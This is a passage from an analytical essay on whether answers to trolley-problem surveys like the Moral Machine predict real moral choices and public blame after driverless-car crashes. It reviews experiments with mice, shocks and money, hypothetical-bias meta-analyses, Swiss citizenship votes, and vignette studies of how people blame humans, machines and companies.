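During the debriefing, students who had faced the real version rated how sure they had been that no shocks would follow. The average was 55%, and only 12 said they had been completely certain. They gave these ratings in the same session in which they learned that the shocks were fake, so hindsight may have raised them. Most also reported strong discomfort, 5.34 out of 7 on average. Colman and colleagues thought discomfort was poor evidence of belief, because Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which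 people wrongly believed they were shocking a stranger, are now so famous. Bostyn and Roets answered that they had asked about doubt directly and that leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results. Still, many participants seem to have been unsure whether a mouse would suffer, which made the test less realistic than a choice with known consequences but more realistic than a questionnaire.

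Virtual reality also falls between written dilemmas and real ones. People act out a dilemma in a simulated scene, sometimes at the wheel of a car, so they see it happen and have to act, but nobody can get hurt. Bostyn and colleagues cited several virtual trolley problems in which people were more willing to sacrifice one to save more than they were on paper, as in the mouse experiment. Choices in the full rehearsal by FeldmanHall and colleagues, which was also vivid and harmless, came close to real behaviour. A simulator may therefore predict behaviour better than a written question, but to confirm this researchers would have to compare simulated and real choices in the same dilemma.

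### What the odds ratios show

The press reported the level gap less often than the finding that students' ratings of the ten dilemmas did not significantly predict what they did to the mice. In the other group, the ratings did predict what students said they would do to the imaginary mice. Bostyn and colleagues reported both links as odds ratios. The odds of pressing the button are the chance that a student presses it divided by the chance that the student doesn't, and the odds ratio is the number by which those odds are multiplied when a student's average rating goes up by one point. It was 2.14 for the imaginary mice and 1.35 for the real ones.

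Suppose a typical student has the same chance of pressing the button as the group as a whole, and compare them with someone whose average rating is one point higher:

| | Typical student | Odds | Odds ratio | New odds | One point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary mice | 66% | 1.94 | 2.14 | 4.15 | 81% |
| Real mice | 84% | 5.25 | 1.35 | 7.09 | 88% |
| Real mice, if the link were as strong | 84% | 5.25 | 2.14 | 11.24 | 92% |

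A one-point difference in ratings goes with a rise of 15 percentage points for the imaginary mice and four for the real ones. But the last row shows that the rise for the real mice would have been only eight points even if the ratings had predicted both choices equally well. So many students pressed the real button that the share pressing it could not rise much with the ratings or any other predictor.

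The estimate of 1.35 is also very uncertain. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7. The true ratio could easily be 1, in which case the ratings did not predict the real choice at all, or 2.14, in which case they predicted it as well as they predicted the imaginary one.

Two psychologists at Tilburg University made a related objection in 2019. Finding a significant link in one group and a nonsignificant link in another does not show that the links differ significantly, and Bostyn and colleagues had not tested that difference. When the critics analyzed all 275 students together, they found no significant difference between the two links, and the ratings did predict the choice across both groups.

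The critics then calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the data. The data were 3.47 times as likely if the links were equally strong as under the critics' alternative hypothesis, which covered a range of possible differences. Statisticians usually call this moderate evidence. It doesn't prove that the links are equally strong, because the experiment had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference if one existed.

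Bostyn and Roets accepted that they should have tested the difference and that the experiment was too small to settle it. They also reported their own Bayes factor, 5.11 in favour of the ratings predicting the imaginary choice better, and inferred that a difference was about 1.5 times as credible as no difference. This inference looks doubtful because the 5.11 seems mostly to reflect which side of zero the estimate falls on, and an estimate can lean clearly to one side while remaining compatible with zero. Bostyn and Roets agreed that neither Bayes factor was strong enough to decide the matter.

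Bostyn and Roets were less willing to give up their result for the real mice. They said their sample of 192 students gave them at least 97% power to detect a link as strong as the one for the imaginary mice. That is hard to reconcile with the wide interval around their estimate, which implies that a true odds ratio of 2.14 would have reached significance only a little more than half the time.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how Bostyn and colleagues had measured the students' views. For every dilemma, students had separately rated the sacrifice and the refusal to make it. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, because the students with the mice had to choose between the two. This gave an odds ratio of 1.56 for the real choice. The result is significant if only effects in the expected direction count (p = 0.038), but not by the usual two-sided test (p = 0.077). With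 the new measure, the Bayes factor in favour of no link fell from the original 5.61 to 0.95, which is almost no evidence either way.

Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction loses information, because someone who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as someone who finds both appalling. That criticism is fair, but if the evidence for "no link" disappears after a reasonable change in the scoring, it was not strong evidence.

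The students' earlier answers did predict how they felt. Those who had approved more of sacrifice on paper were quicker to press the real button, had fewer doubts about their choice and were less uncomfortable. Each extra point of approval went with about 0.7 points less discomfort on a seven-point scale. Bostyn and colleagues concluded from the experiment as a whole that research on hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior". Their data support a narrower conclusion. The share of people who say they would act can differ greatly from the share who do, and the experiment couldn't establish whether dilemma answers help identify which individuals will act.

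Bostyn, Roets and others published a replication of the mouse experiment in *Collabra: Psychology* in 2025. Dickinson cites it in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) when he says that attempts to stage the dilemma with mice have "yielded mixed results".

### Real shocks and real money

A team that again included Bostyn and Roets replaced the mice with people in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025). In two studies, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive painful electric shocks or to shock a third person instead. The possible victims were working with the researchers, and the shocks were minor but real. This removes the doubt about whether anybody would suffer, and the sample is about four times as large as the one in the mouse study. In Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, one of the researchers says participants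 could walk up to a person and look them in the eyes before choosing to shock them.

Participants' answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did in the experiment. This contradicts the broad reading of the mouse study, that dilemma answers don't predict behavior at all. With only a moderate link, though, predictions based on those answers will still be wrong for many individuals. Neither how close participants stood to the possible victims nor whether the victims were men or women significantly affected the choice.

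Every participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to share the pain more fairly. No fixed answer from an earlier questionnaire could have predicted both choices of someone who switched. One-off dilemmas, including those in the Moral Machine, can't capture this concern for fairness because they leave out who was harmed before. A concern for taking turns may extend to cars, since many people accepted the alternating rule that Paulo and colleagues offered.

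Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues also asked participants for their reasons. Some wanted to avoid responsibility, and some thought pain was easier to bear when two people shared it. Someone who thought this might let two people receive shocks out of concern for their welfare. A survey that records only the choice would group this person with someone who refuses on principle to harm anyone, although the two could react quite differently to a new case.

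Dickinson tested prediction over a much longer period, returning to people who had answered ordinary life-and-death trolley problems online four to five years earlier. Of these, 301 took part again. This time bags of money stood on the tracks, each representing another participant's $1 bonus. There were 15 scenarios, with zero, one, three or five bags on each track. Participants could do nothing and let the trolley destroy the money on the main track, or pull a lever and destroy the money on the side track. The computer picked some participants and one scenario at random and actually carried out the choice. The person choosing always kept their own bonus.

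Dickinson then checked whether people who had behaved in a certain way in the old dilemmas were more likely to do the same with the money, allowing for age, sex and a few other traits. He had registered in advance that he expected a positive link, so he used one-tailed tests, which look for effects only in the expected direction and make it easier for such effects to reach statistical significance.

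| What the person did with the money | Increase in probability if they had done the same in the old dilemmas | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| Always destroyed as little as possible | 13 points | 0.003 |
| Did so whenever there was money on both tracks | 7 points | 0.058 |
| At least once, failed to pull the lever when it would have saved money | 18 points | 0.035 |
| At least once, pulled the lever when it saved nothing | 13 points | 0.072 |
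| At least once, pulled the lever when it made the loss worse | 5 points | not significant |

Only two of the five links are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The 18-point effect depends on the roughly 14 people out of 301 who ever failed to pull the lever when it would have saved money. The 13-point effect at the top is more reliable, but it includes easy scenarios in which one track was empty and a person could save everyone's bonus. In the scenarios that resemble a sacrificial dilemma, with money on both tracks, the link was seven points and just missed significance. An appendix repeats the tests with more personality measures, but it lists the same effect for nearly every outcome, which looks like a copying error.

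With those reservations, it is impressive that answers from four or five years earlier had any predictive power. Most surveys of driverless cars would have to forecast reactions over a similar period. But the stakes were tiny, and about 87% of participants always destroyed the smaller sum when there was money on both tracks. Guessing that everyone would do this, without looking at their earlier answers, would have been right for most people.

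Dickinson also found, as did Bostyn and colleagues, that personality traits related to a lack of empathy were linked to people's hypothetical answers but did little to predict the corresponding real choices. In Dickinson's data, a measure of how carefully people reason better predicted what they did with the money. Part of what a dilemma survey measures may therefore be specific to imagined cases.

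### Choosing for oneself and judging others

Plunkett and Greene thought that much of this research wrongly judges trolley problems by whether they predict individual conduct. They compared this to criticising an optical illusion because it doesn't measure how well people see. They valued the dilemmas for what the contrast between cases can reveal, such as why people approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing someone off the footbridge. This is a reasonable defence of trolley problems as a tool for studying the mind, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the answers to forecast a backlash.

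Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) offered a defence closer to the Moral Machine's purpose. They argued that hardly anyone will have to choose whom to save, but everybody judges the people who do, and hypothetical dilemmas are well suited to studying those judgments. They also noted that people tend to judge harshly those who sacrifice one person to save several, even though the mouse experiment suggests that most would do the same. If this applies to machines, critics could condemn a car company for a decision that most of them would have made themselves.

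None of these experiments tested whether people's answers predict how they react to harm caused by AI, because no participant judged a machine. Participants kept the money, clicked the switch or pressed the button themselves. The observers in the quiz were in the position most like the public's after a crash, but they were judging another person, and they said what that person should do, not how they felt about a loss that had already happened. The researchers also didn't record whether people who disliked someone else's decision took any action, such as complaining or demanding a new rule. A student who sent the shock to a single mouse might still be furious with a company whose car made the same trade-off with a pedestrian.

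## When stated choices match real ones outside the laboratory

The best evidence that surveys predict real choices comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, then voted on them one at a time. Applicants with more yes votes than no votes became Swiss. They had far more at stake than in any laboratory dilemma, and voters could not impress anyone with their choices because the ballot was secret.

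### Surveys and secret votes on citizenship

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes to test the family of methods that includes the Moral Machine. In 2014 they surveyed a random sample of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. Each person judged invented applicants in ten rounds. The applicants varied at random in sex, age, country of origin, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. These attributes closely matched the information on the leaflets.

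The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five formats. Some people read about one applicant at a time, either in a short paragraph similar to those on the leaflets or in a table resembling a CV. Others saw two applicants, again in paragraphs or in a table, and accepted or rejected each. The fifth group saw two applicants in a table but had to pick one, as in the Moral Machine. Students and staff at a university in Zurich also later answered this forced-choice version.

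In the real votes, country of origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. People had a reason to hide this preference from researchers, because the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin.

| Format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with the pattern in real votes |
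|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
| Forced choice, students and staff | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

The errors are the differences between the effects of 21 characteristics, such as coming from Turkey or having a good education, in the survey and their effects in the referendum. To calculate the correlations, the researchers predicted each real applicant's chance of rejection twice, once from the survey answers and once from the pattern in the real votes, and compared the two sets of predictions.

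The table with two applicants did best and reproduced the penalty for Turks and Yugoslavs almost exactly. Its average error was two points, but errors were likely to be small because most characteristics hardly affected the real votes. Even the single paragraph, which failed to detect the penalty, had an average error of only four points. The correlations are a better guide, and 0.75 is high for a survey conducted more than ten years after the votes.

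Among the local voters, the single paragraph did worst on most measures, even though it looked most like the leaflets. Hainmueller and colleagues suspected that people paid less attention to it. In that format, 72% accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% for the table with two applicants, and accepting everyone gives no information about which characteristics matter. Comparing two cases seems to make people think harder, which supports the Moral Machine's design. The forced-choice table, the tested format most similar to the Moral Machine, also reproduced the penalty by origin very well, but it exaggerated the advantage of applicants born in Switzerland by 21 points.

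The same forced-choice table predicted the votes badly when students and staff answered it. They gave Turks and Yugoslavs no penalty and were harder on Germans and Austrians. They may have reported their own views accurately but differed from the people who voted in those municipalities. A forecast based on their answers would still have been wrong. The Moral Machine may have the same problem, because its users were also self-selected.

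No format came close to predicting the share of applicants that voters rejected, except by accident. The best format predicted 21%, but the actual share was 37%. A forced choice can't measure this share because it makes people reject exactly half of the applicants. The Moral Machine also uses forced choices, so it has the same limitation.

*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) explains why a survey can get the effect of a treatment right and the average response wrong, or the reverse. Suppose shoppers say they would pay $4 for a plain carton of eggs and $5 for one with a sustainability label, but in the shop they will pay only $4 for either. A researcher who tested only the plain carton would find no hypothetical bias, although the label's effect appeared only in the survey answers. When Fitzgerald reanalysed three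 experiments, the bias in the average and the bias in an effect sometimes had opposite signs. A survey could therefore correctly predict how many people would be angry about a crash but be wrong about whether a child's death would make them angrier.

### How far people misstate what they would pay

Economists have studied errors in level for decades, mostly by comparing what people say they would pay with what they do pay. They often express hypothetical bias as a ratio:

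hypothetical bias ratio = stated payment ÷ actual payment

A ratio of 1 means no bias, and 1.5 means that people overstate their payment by 50%.

In 2001, the economists List and Gallet combined the results of earlier experiments and found that the ratio of stated to actual payments averaged about three. In 2005, Murphy, Allen and colleagues found a smaller gap in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. They included only studies that used the same method for the stated and the actual payment, which left 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio was 2.60 but the median was only 1.35, mostly because of a few extreme results. The ten largest ratios averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54.

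Later reviews mostly fall between these figures. Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, and stated spending was about double actual spending, according to Crane (2018) in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which uses 462 observations from 87 studies, also reports a factor of two. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) looked at consumer goods alone in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* and found an average overstatement of 21%.

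The forecast depends heavily on which ratio is used. Suppose a driverless taxi company asks customers what they would pay each month for a human to monitor every ride remotely, and the average answer is $27. Dividing by the median ratio of 1.35 gives a forecast of $20. The mean ratio of 2.60 gives about $10, List and Gallet's ratio gives $9, and the ratio for consumer goods gives about $22. The right correction depends on whether this is an ordinary case or one of the rare cases with a very large bias. Murphy and colleagues couldn't work out what the rare cases had in common, though they did find that the bias grows with the amount people state.

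Asking people to choose between options doesn't reliably solve the problem. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in choice-based formats, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring what people would pay from their choices among products overstated it by about ten percentage points more than asking them directly.

Some corrections look promising. In Penn and Hu's analysis, asking people how certain they were of their answers reduced the gap by 99%, and stressing that honest answers mattered reduced it by 95%. Warning people about hypothetical bias reduced it by 41%, but this method has a mixed record. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga's *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* examined 12 articles that tested such warnings, and only three found them clearly effective. Anyone forecasting a boycott could at least ask people how sure they are that they would stop riding.

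In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Twelve of the 14 transport studies found significant bias, whereas seven of the ten health studies found little or none. In several of the transport studies, people unexpectedly understated what they would pay. Drivers on an American toll road, for example, paid more to avoid congestion than their survey answers had implied. In a laboratory experiment on unexpected waiting, the stated value of the time was 70% of the real value.

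Haghani and colleagues suggest that people who are calm when they answer a survey underestimate how strongly they will feel later, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. For example, sitting in a traffic jam is more unpleasant than imagining one. The same could be true of anger, so someone who has just seen a dead child's photograph in the news may react more strongly than they expected to when they answered cartoon dilemmas on a website.

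Moral questions can also lead people to overstate what they would do. In one pair of experiments in the same review, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher, perhaps because supporting wildlife made them feel good. Saying that a car should spare a child may bring a similar satisfaction. Answers to moral questions can therefore either understate or exaggerate future anger, so there is no good reason to reduce the predicted backlash by a ratio taken from the payment studies.

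### Conditions for a good prediction

Surveys seem to do best when people know the decision from experience. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) combined ten studies that compared survey predictions with the same people's real health choices, such as whether to get a vaccine. The predictions were correct for 89% of those who took up the product or service but only 52% of those who didn't. The invented poll of taxi customers at the start had almost the same error rates and still predicted three times too many departures.

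Voting is another familiar act. *Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior of Decided and Undecided Voters in Swiss Referendums* reports a pretest in which how people intended to vote and how they voted had a correlation of 0.81. The people Hainmueller and colleagues analysed were also familiar with voting, since all of them said they had taken part in citizenship referendums. Machine dilemmas are far less familiar. Haghani and colleagues give self-driving vehicles as an example of something people can't judge from experience, and even regular passengers have rarely had to decide what to do after one of their taxi company's vehicles killed someone.

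Stated choices also match real ones better when people know what each choice will lead to. Swiss voters knew that a majority of yes votes meant citizenship, just as the survey implied. Moral Machine users could see exactly who would die. After a real crash, the facts emerge slowly, and people may never learn what would have happened if the car had swerved.

The Swiss survey matched votes cast more than a decade earlier, which suggests that a survey and a decision don't have to be close in time to agree. Attitudes to immigration in those municipalities had probably changed little. Haghani and colleagues describe a study of socially responsible products in which a survey predicted the first market shares very accurately but the later ones poorly. Consumers had time to learn and adjust, which a single survey can't measure. The length of the delay matters less than how much people's views change,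 and views on driverless cars have had plenty of reason to change since the Moral Machine collected its answers in 2016 and 2017.

The last condition is that people face the same options in reality as in the survey. Swiss voters did, but machine dilemmas fail this condition more clearly than any of the others.

### Predicting the public rather than the person

Defenders of surveys can argue that a regulator trying to predict a collective backlash doesn't need to know which individuals will protest, and that people's individual errors may cancel out. Research on how pedestrians choose an escape route, which Haghani and colleagues also review, offers some support, because the gap between stated and real choices was smaller for the crowd as a whole than for individual decisions. The Swiss survey likewise predicted which kinds of applicant would do well, though no one checked whether it could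 predict a particular person's vote.

But errors cancel only if they point in different directions, so a bigger sample won't help if nearly everyone overstates their reaction or nearly everyone understates it. The Swiss survey's 21% was already a forecast for the whole electorate, and it was 16 points too low. Hainmueller and colleagues note that polls tend to predict election results well but consistently overestimate how many people will vote. Forecasting backlash is more like forecasting turnout, because both depend on how many people care enough to act.

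The Swiss result supports forecasts about patterns more than forecasts about size. It therefore gives much less support to the Moral Machine's prediction of a "strong backlash" over children than to its ranking of countries on jaywalkers.

Even the ranking may not be as accurate as the Swiss survey's. In both the survey and the referendum, people decided whether to accept or reject an applicant based on the same few facts. Hainmueller and colleagues chose these votes because the leaflets made such a close match possible, and they warned that surveys might be less accurate elsewhere. After a crash, nobody asks the public to choose the victim, and people may respond to things that weren't in the dilemma, such as the company's conduct.

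People also have more control over some outcomes of a crash than over others. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment using real-world behavioral data* draws on a psychological theory in which intentions predict behaviour less well when people have little control over it. Anyone can stop taking driverless taxis, but changing the law takes many people, so a survey of intentions should predict lost customers better than it predicts new rules. Researchers could come closer to the Swiss test by showing people news reports of crashes with randomly varied details, asking whether they would keep riding, and comparing the answers with passenger numbers after real crashes.

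## Why judging a crash differs from choosing in a dilemma

When people hear that someone has died in a crash, they want to know whose fault it was. Their answer also affects the other kinds of acceptance, because a blamed company can lose customers and face new rules. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how people decide who is to blame for a harm, and most of the considerations in it never come up in a dilemma survey.

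### From harm to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish three kinds of moral judgment. People affirm norms (cars should spare children), evaluate events (it was wrong to swerve) and evaluate those responsible (the company is to blame). Moral Machine participants chose what the car should do, which is a judgment about norms.

Unlike the other judgments, blame also requires grounds, which Malle and colleagues call its warrant. Someone can call an act wrong without explaining why, but someone who says that a driver deserves blame has to be able to explain it. Moral Machine users never had to give grounds for their choices. Anger doesn't require grounds either. People can be angry about bad weather, so an angry public doesn't necessarily blame anyone.

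In their "path model", people work through these questions:

1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did whoever caused it do so intentionally?
4. If so, what were their reasons? Good reasons reduce the blame to a minimum, and bad ones raise it to the maximum.
5. If not, should they have prevented it, and could they have?

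People ask either question 4 or question 5, depending on whether the harm was intentional. If a driver runs over a cyclist on purpose, people want to know why. If the driver didn't mean to, they ask whether the driver should have been watching the road and could have stopped in time.

People can answer these questions quickly and without realizing it. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the theory, Spellman argued that blame may also affect what people see as the cause. On this view, both judgments depend on imagining how events could have gone differently. People may therefore follow the steps in a less orderly way than the list suggests, but they weigh the same considerations.

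### One crash, step by step

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a street. According to Awad and Levine (2020), neither the car nor its backup driver noticed the pedestrian at first. A few seconds before the impact, the car determined that it should brake but didn't, and the driver braked too late.

| Question | In the Uber crash | In a Moral Machine dilemma |
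|---|---|---|
| Did something bad happen? | A pedestrian died | Someone dies whatever the car does |
| Who caused it? | Possibly the car, the company, the backup driver or the pedestrian | The car |
| Was it intentional? | No | The car selects its victims |
| Were the reasons good? | Does not arise | This is what users judge |
| Who had a duty to prevent it? | The backup driver and the company both had duties | Left out |
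| Could they have prevented it? | Depends on what they could have seen, known and done | No, by design |

Answers to the Moral Machine concern the reasons for an intentional act, but the Uber crash was unintentional. Knowing exactly whom people want cars to spare is therefore not enough to predict whom they would blame for this death. Blame depends on duty, negligence (carelessness by someone with a duty to take care) and foresight, such as whether the company knew that its car might fail to brake.

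If a company had programmed its cars to hit old people rather than children, people would ask why, and the dilemma answers would become relevant. De Freitas and Cikara found outrage at cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, which is consistent with this. So the forecast of a backlash over children could apply to a crash in which the car's programming demonstrably selected the victim, but not to one in which the car failed to brake.

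Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, tested how much these considerations matter. They asked 2,647 people to investigate an invented collision in which a taxi, driven either by a human or by itself, injured the driver of another car. Participants then received five pieces of evidence about whether the taxi's driver intended the crash, wanted it, could have foreseen it, could have prevented it and tried to prevent it. Each piece could point either way, so with the two kinds of driver there were 64 versions of the story.

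Average blame ranged from 43 to 92 out of 100, although the collision and the injury were always the same. In the 14 versions that drew the most blame, the driver had made no effort to prevent the crash. Evidence of intention raised blame by 12 points for a human but only six for a self-driving taxi. People seem to give less weight to intention when judging a machine, which is another reason for caution about the backlash forecast.

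Drivers who were less capable of preventing the crash got 4.6 points more blame, although the path model predicts less. People may think that an incapable driver shouldn't be on the road.

### When a human and a machine both make mistakes

Nearly all the evidence on how people divide blame between humans and machines comes from vignettes, short stories that participants know are invented, so it is as hypothetical as the Moral Machine. Awad and Levine argued that this matters less for blame, because the known gaps between hypothetical and real morality mostly concern what people do, not how they judge others. That is plausible, but they also acknowledged that real crashes come with emotional details, opinion pieces and the views of community leaders.

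*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) mentions a rare exception, an analysis of social media comments about automated vehicle crashes. The commenters blamed the automated systems and the human drivers. They also blamed the publicity for the vehicles, which a short vignette is unlikely to mention.

Awad, Levine and their co-authors, several of whom had worked on the Moral Machine, ran five vignette studies with American participants. In most of the stories, a car has a main driver and a backup driver, each either a human or a machine, and the backup driver is supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. In one kind of story, the main driver is safely on course when the backup driver wrongly steers into a pedestrian. In the other kind, both drivers make a mistake, as the main driver heads for a pedestrian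 and the backup driver fails to steer into the empty lane.

When only the backup driver had made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on the backup driver, whether human or machine. When both had, the machine got off more lightly. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings from the first study, in which 786 people rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100:

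| Main driver and backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human, backed up by a machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine, backed up by a human | 57 | 73 |
| Two humans | 74 | 74 |
| Two machines | 68 | 69 |

The humans' ratings hardly depended on who shared the car with them, but a machine's rating fell by 11 to 15 points when it shared the car with a human instead of another machine.

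The researchers concluded that the public may react too weakly to faulty automation. They expected juries to let manufacturers off when both drivers had made a mistake, and suggested that federal safety rules might be necessary. The size of the effect across the five studies makes this less convincing:

| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra blame for the human when both were at fault |
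|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short story | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short story | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Short story with a dilemma | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 points |

The fifth study is the best guide to the American public because it used both a nationally representative sample and realistic articles. Humans still got more blame in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, so the direction of the effect seems fairly reliable. But a gap of 2.6 points is a weak basis for predicting what juries will do.

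The third study comes closest to directly comparing crashes and dilemmas. It used the same cars and drivers, but the choice was between killing five pedestrians and killing one. When both drivers let the car hit the five, the gap between human and machine was about a fifth of that in the second study. Participants were also more lenient overall. They rated the machine at about 36 as main driver, compared with 57 when it could have avoided hitting anyone.

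Awad and Levine took the remaining gap as a sign that their findings may hold in dilemmas too. But anyone who tested only the dilemma would have greatly underestimated how much people blamed the drivers and how much that blame differed between them. People are apparently much less forgiving when the driver could have avoided hurting anyone, as real drivers often can.

### When the machine drives alone

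Other experiments seem to show the reverse, with machines getting more blame than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), participants each read several stories in which a lone driver makes a mistake and crashes. The driver was always human for some participants and always a machine for others. The first study had 198 participants and compared simple situations with complex ones, which demand more skill. The second had 317 and added novel situations, which a driver is unlikely to have met before, such as a stationary vehicle that the driver can pass only by illegally crossing the central line.

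People made allowances for difficulty. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants didn't make different allowances for humans and machines, though this would have been reasonable because software can react faster than a person but may struggle with something new. They blamed machines more in both novel and complex situations. In simple situations, they blamed machines more in the first study, but the second was inconclusive.

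These results conflict with Awad and Levine's less than they seem to. Franklin and colleagues compared two cars with one driver each, so people who read about a machine had no human driver to blame instead. In Awad and Levine's experiments, people blamed the machine less than the human when the two shared a car and both made mistakes. Their second study also included cars with a single driver, and when that driver failed to steer into the empty lane, ratings for the machine and the human both averaged about 76. Franklin and colleagues' second study also found no clear difference in simple situations like this one.

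Blame also depends on how much people know about the crash. When Stojilović and colleagues told participants only that the taxi and the other car collided, participants gave the self-driving taxi 64 points of blame and the human taxi driver 60. The difference disappeared after they saw all five pieces of evidence. People seem to fill in missing details in ways that count against the machine. If they do the same with news reports, a driverless car will look worst in the first days after a crash, before investigators have established much.

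Professional training may not remove this tendency. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave more than 900 trial judges descriptions of accidents that were identical except for whether a human or a machine was driving. The judges assigned more liability to the self-driving vehicle and treated the same injuries as more serious when it had caused them. Assessing the harm is the first step in the path model, so the machine was at a disadvantage from the start.

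Franklin and colleagues found that participants thought machines were more likely than humans to make mistakes, which counts against the idea that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. They suggested that people may still hold machines to a higher standard, but their data couldn't confirm this. Spellman's point about imagined alternatives may explain how this could happen. When deciding whether a crash could have been avoided, people may compare a human with a reasonably attentive driver but a machine with a perfect one, because engineers could always have programmed it differently. People could then blame a driverless car even for a crash that was someone else's fault.

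People readily blame the company when a machine drives alone. Stojilović and colleagues found that people gave the taxi company 68 points of blame if its taxi was self-driving and 35 if a human was driving. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people divided blame for crashes with pedestrians among five parties. They put little blame on the user of a fully autonomous vehicle and a lot on the manufacturer and government.

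### Blaming the nearest human

Most automated cars on sale still need a human to supervise them, and even trained pilots struggle to monitor an autopilot for long periods. In an online experiment, 250 people read about a car that had been driving itself for a long time when it suddenly prompted its driver to take over. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming, and the distraction had lasted for seconds or minutes.

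Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness of the situation, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to avoid the crash. Yet drivers who seemed less able to avoid the crash did not get significantly less blame. Drivers who had been daydreaming, which they hadn't chosen to do, got about as much blame as drivers who had been using the entertainment system. The car and its manufacturer got far less blame than the driver, and their share did not grow when the driver was less able to intervene.

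In the path model, people who could not have prevented a harm should get little blame for it. Participants' comments suggest why they blamed these drivers anyway. Many thought that anyone who chooses to use such a car has agreed to supervise it and should expect it to fail, so they were in effect blaming the driver for that earlier choice. One objection is that few buyers know how badly people supervise machines, and the participants may not have known either.

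Madeleine Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automation failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

This pattern doesn't always hold. The Society for Risk Analysis press release *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study in which people were more likely to blame a car's automation and its manufacturer than the driver supervising it. So vignettes don't firmly predict how people will react to crashes involving driver assistance, or even whom they will blame most.

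People assign some blame even to those who had no control. When Awad and Levine described a fully automated car that hit a pedestrian, participants still gave the person inside about 30 out of 100 points of blame. *Not in Control, but Liable?* suggests this is partly because people expect the occupants of such cars to foresee that harm is possible.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi put the question to people who might one day be those occupants. They surveyed 34 fire-service staff at a single station in Himeji, Japan, about ambulances that drive themselves, with no need for the crew to touch the wheel or pedals. The staff considered a crash on an ordinary drive and one on an emergency run:

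| Most responsible for a crash | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| The crew's organisation | 5 | 6 |

So most of the staff would blame people in their own position for the failure of a machine they weren't driving. Trust in the ambulance and willingness to ride in it were clearly lower for emergency runs, but 30 of the 34 named the same responsible party in both cases. With so few people from one station, the percentages mean little for other places, but the survey shows that trust in a vehicle can fall with little effect on whom people hold responsible. Blame could also affect use more directly, as one respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

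### Knowing how it ended

People who judge a real crash know that it ended badly. This can lead to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision worse because of its result, even if the result was partly luck. Suppose two cars brake equally late, and one stops just short of a pedestrian while the other kills one. The software was equally bad in both, but only the fatal crash will be in the news. In the path model, people may never ask who should have done better unless harm has occurred.

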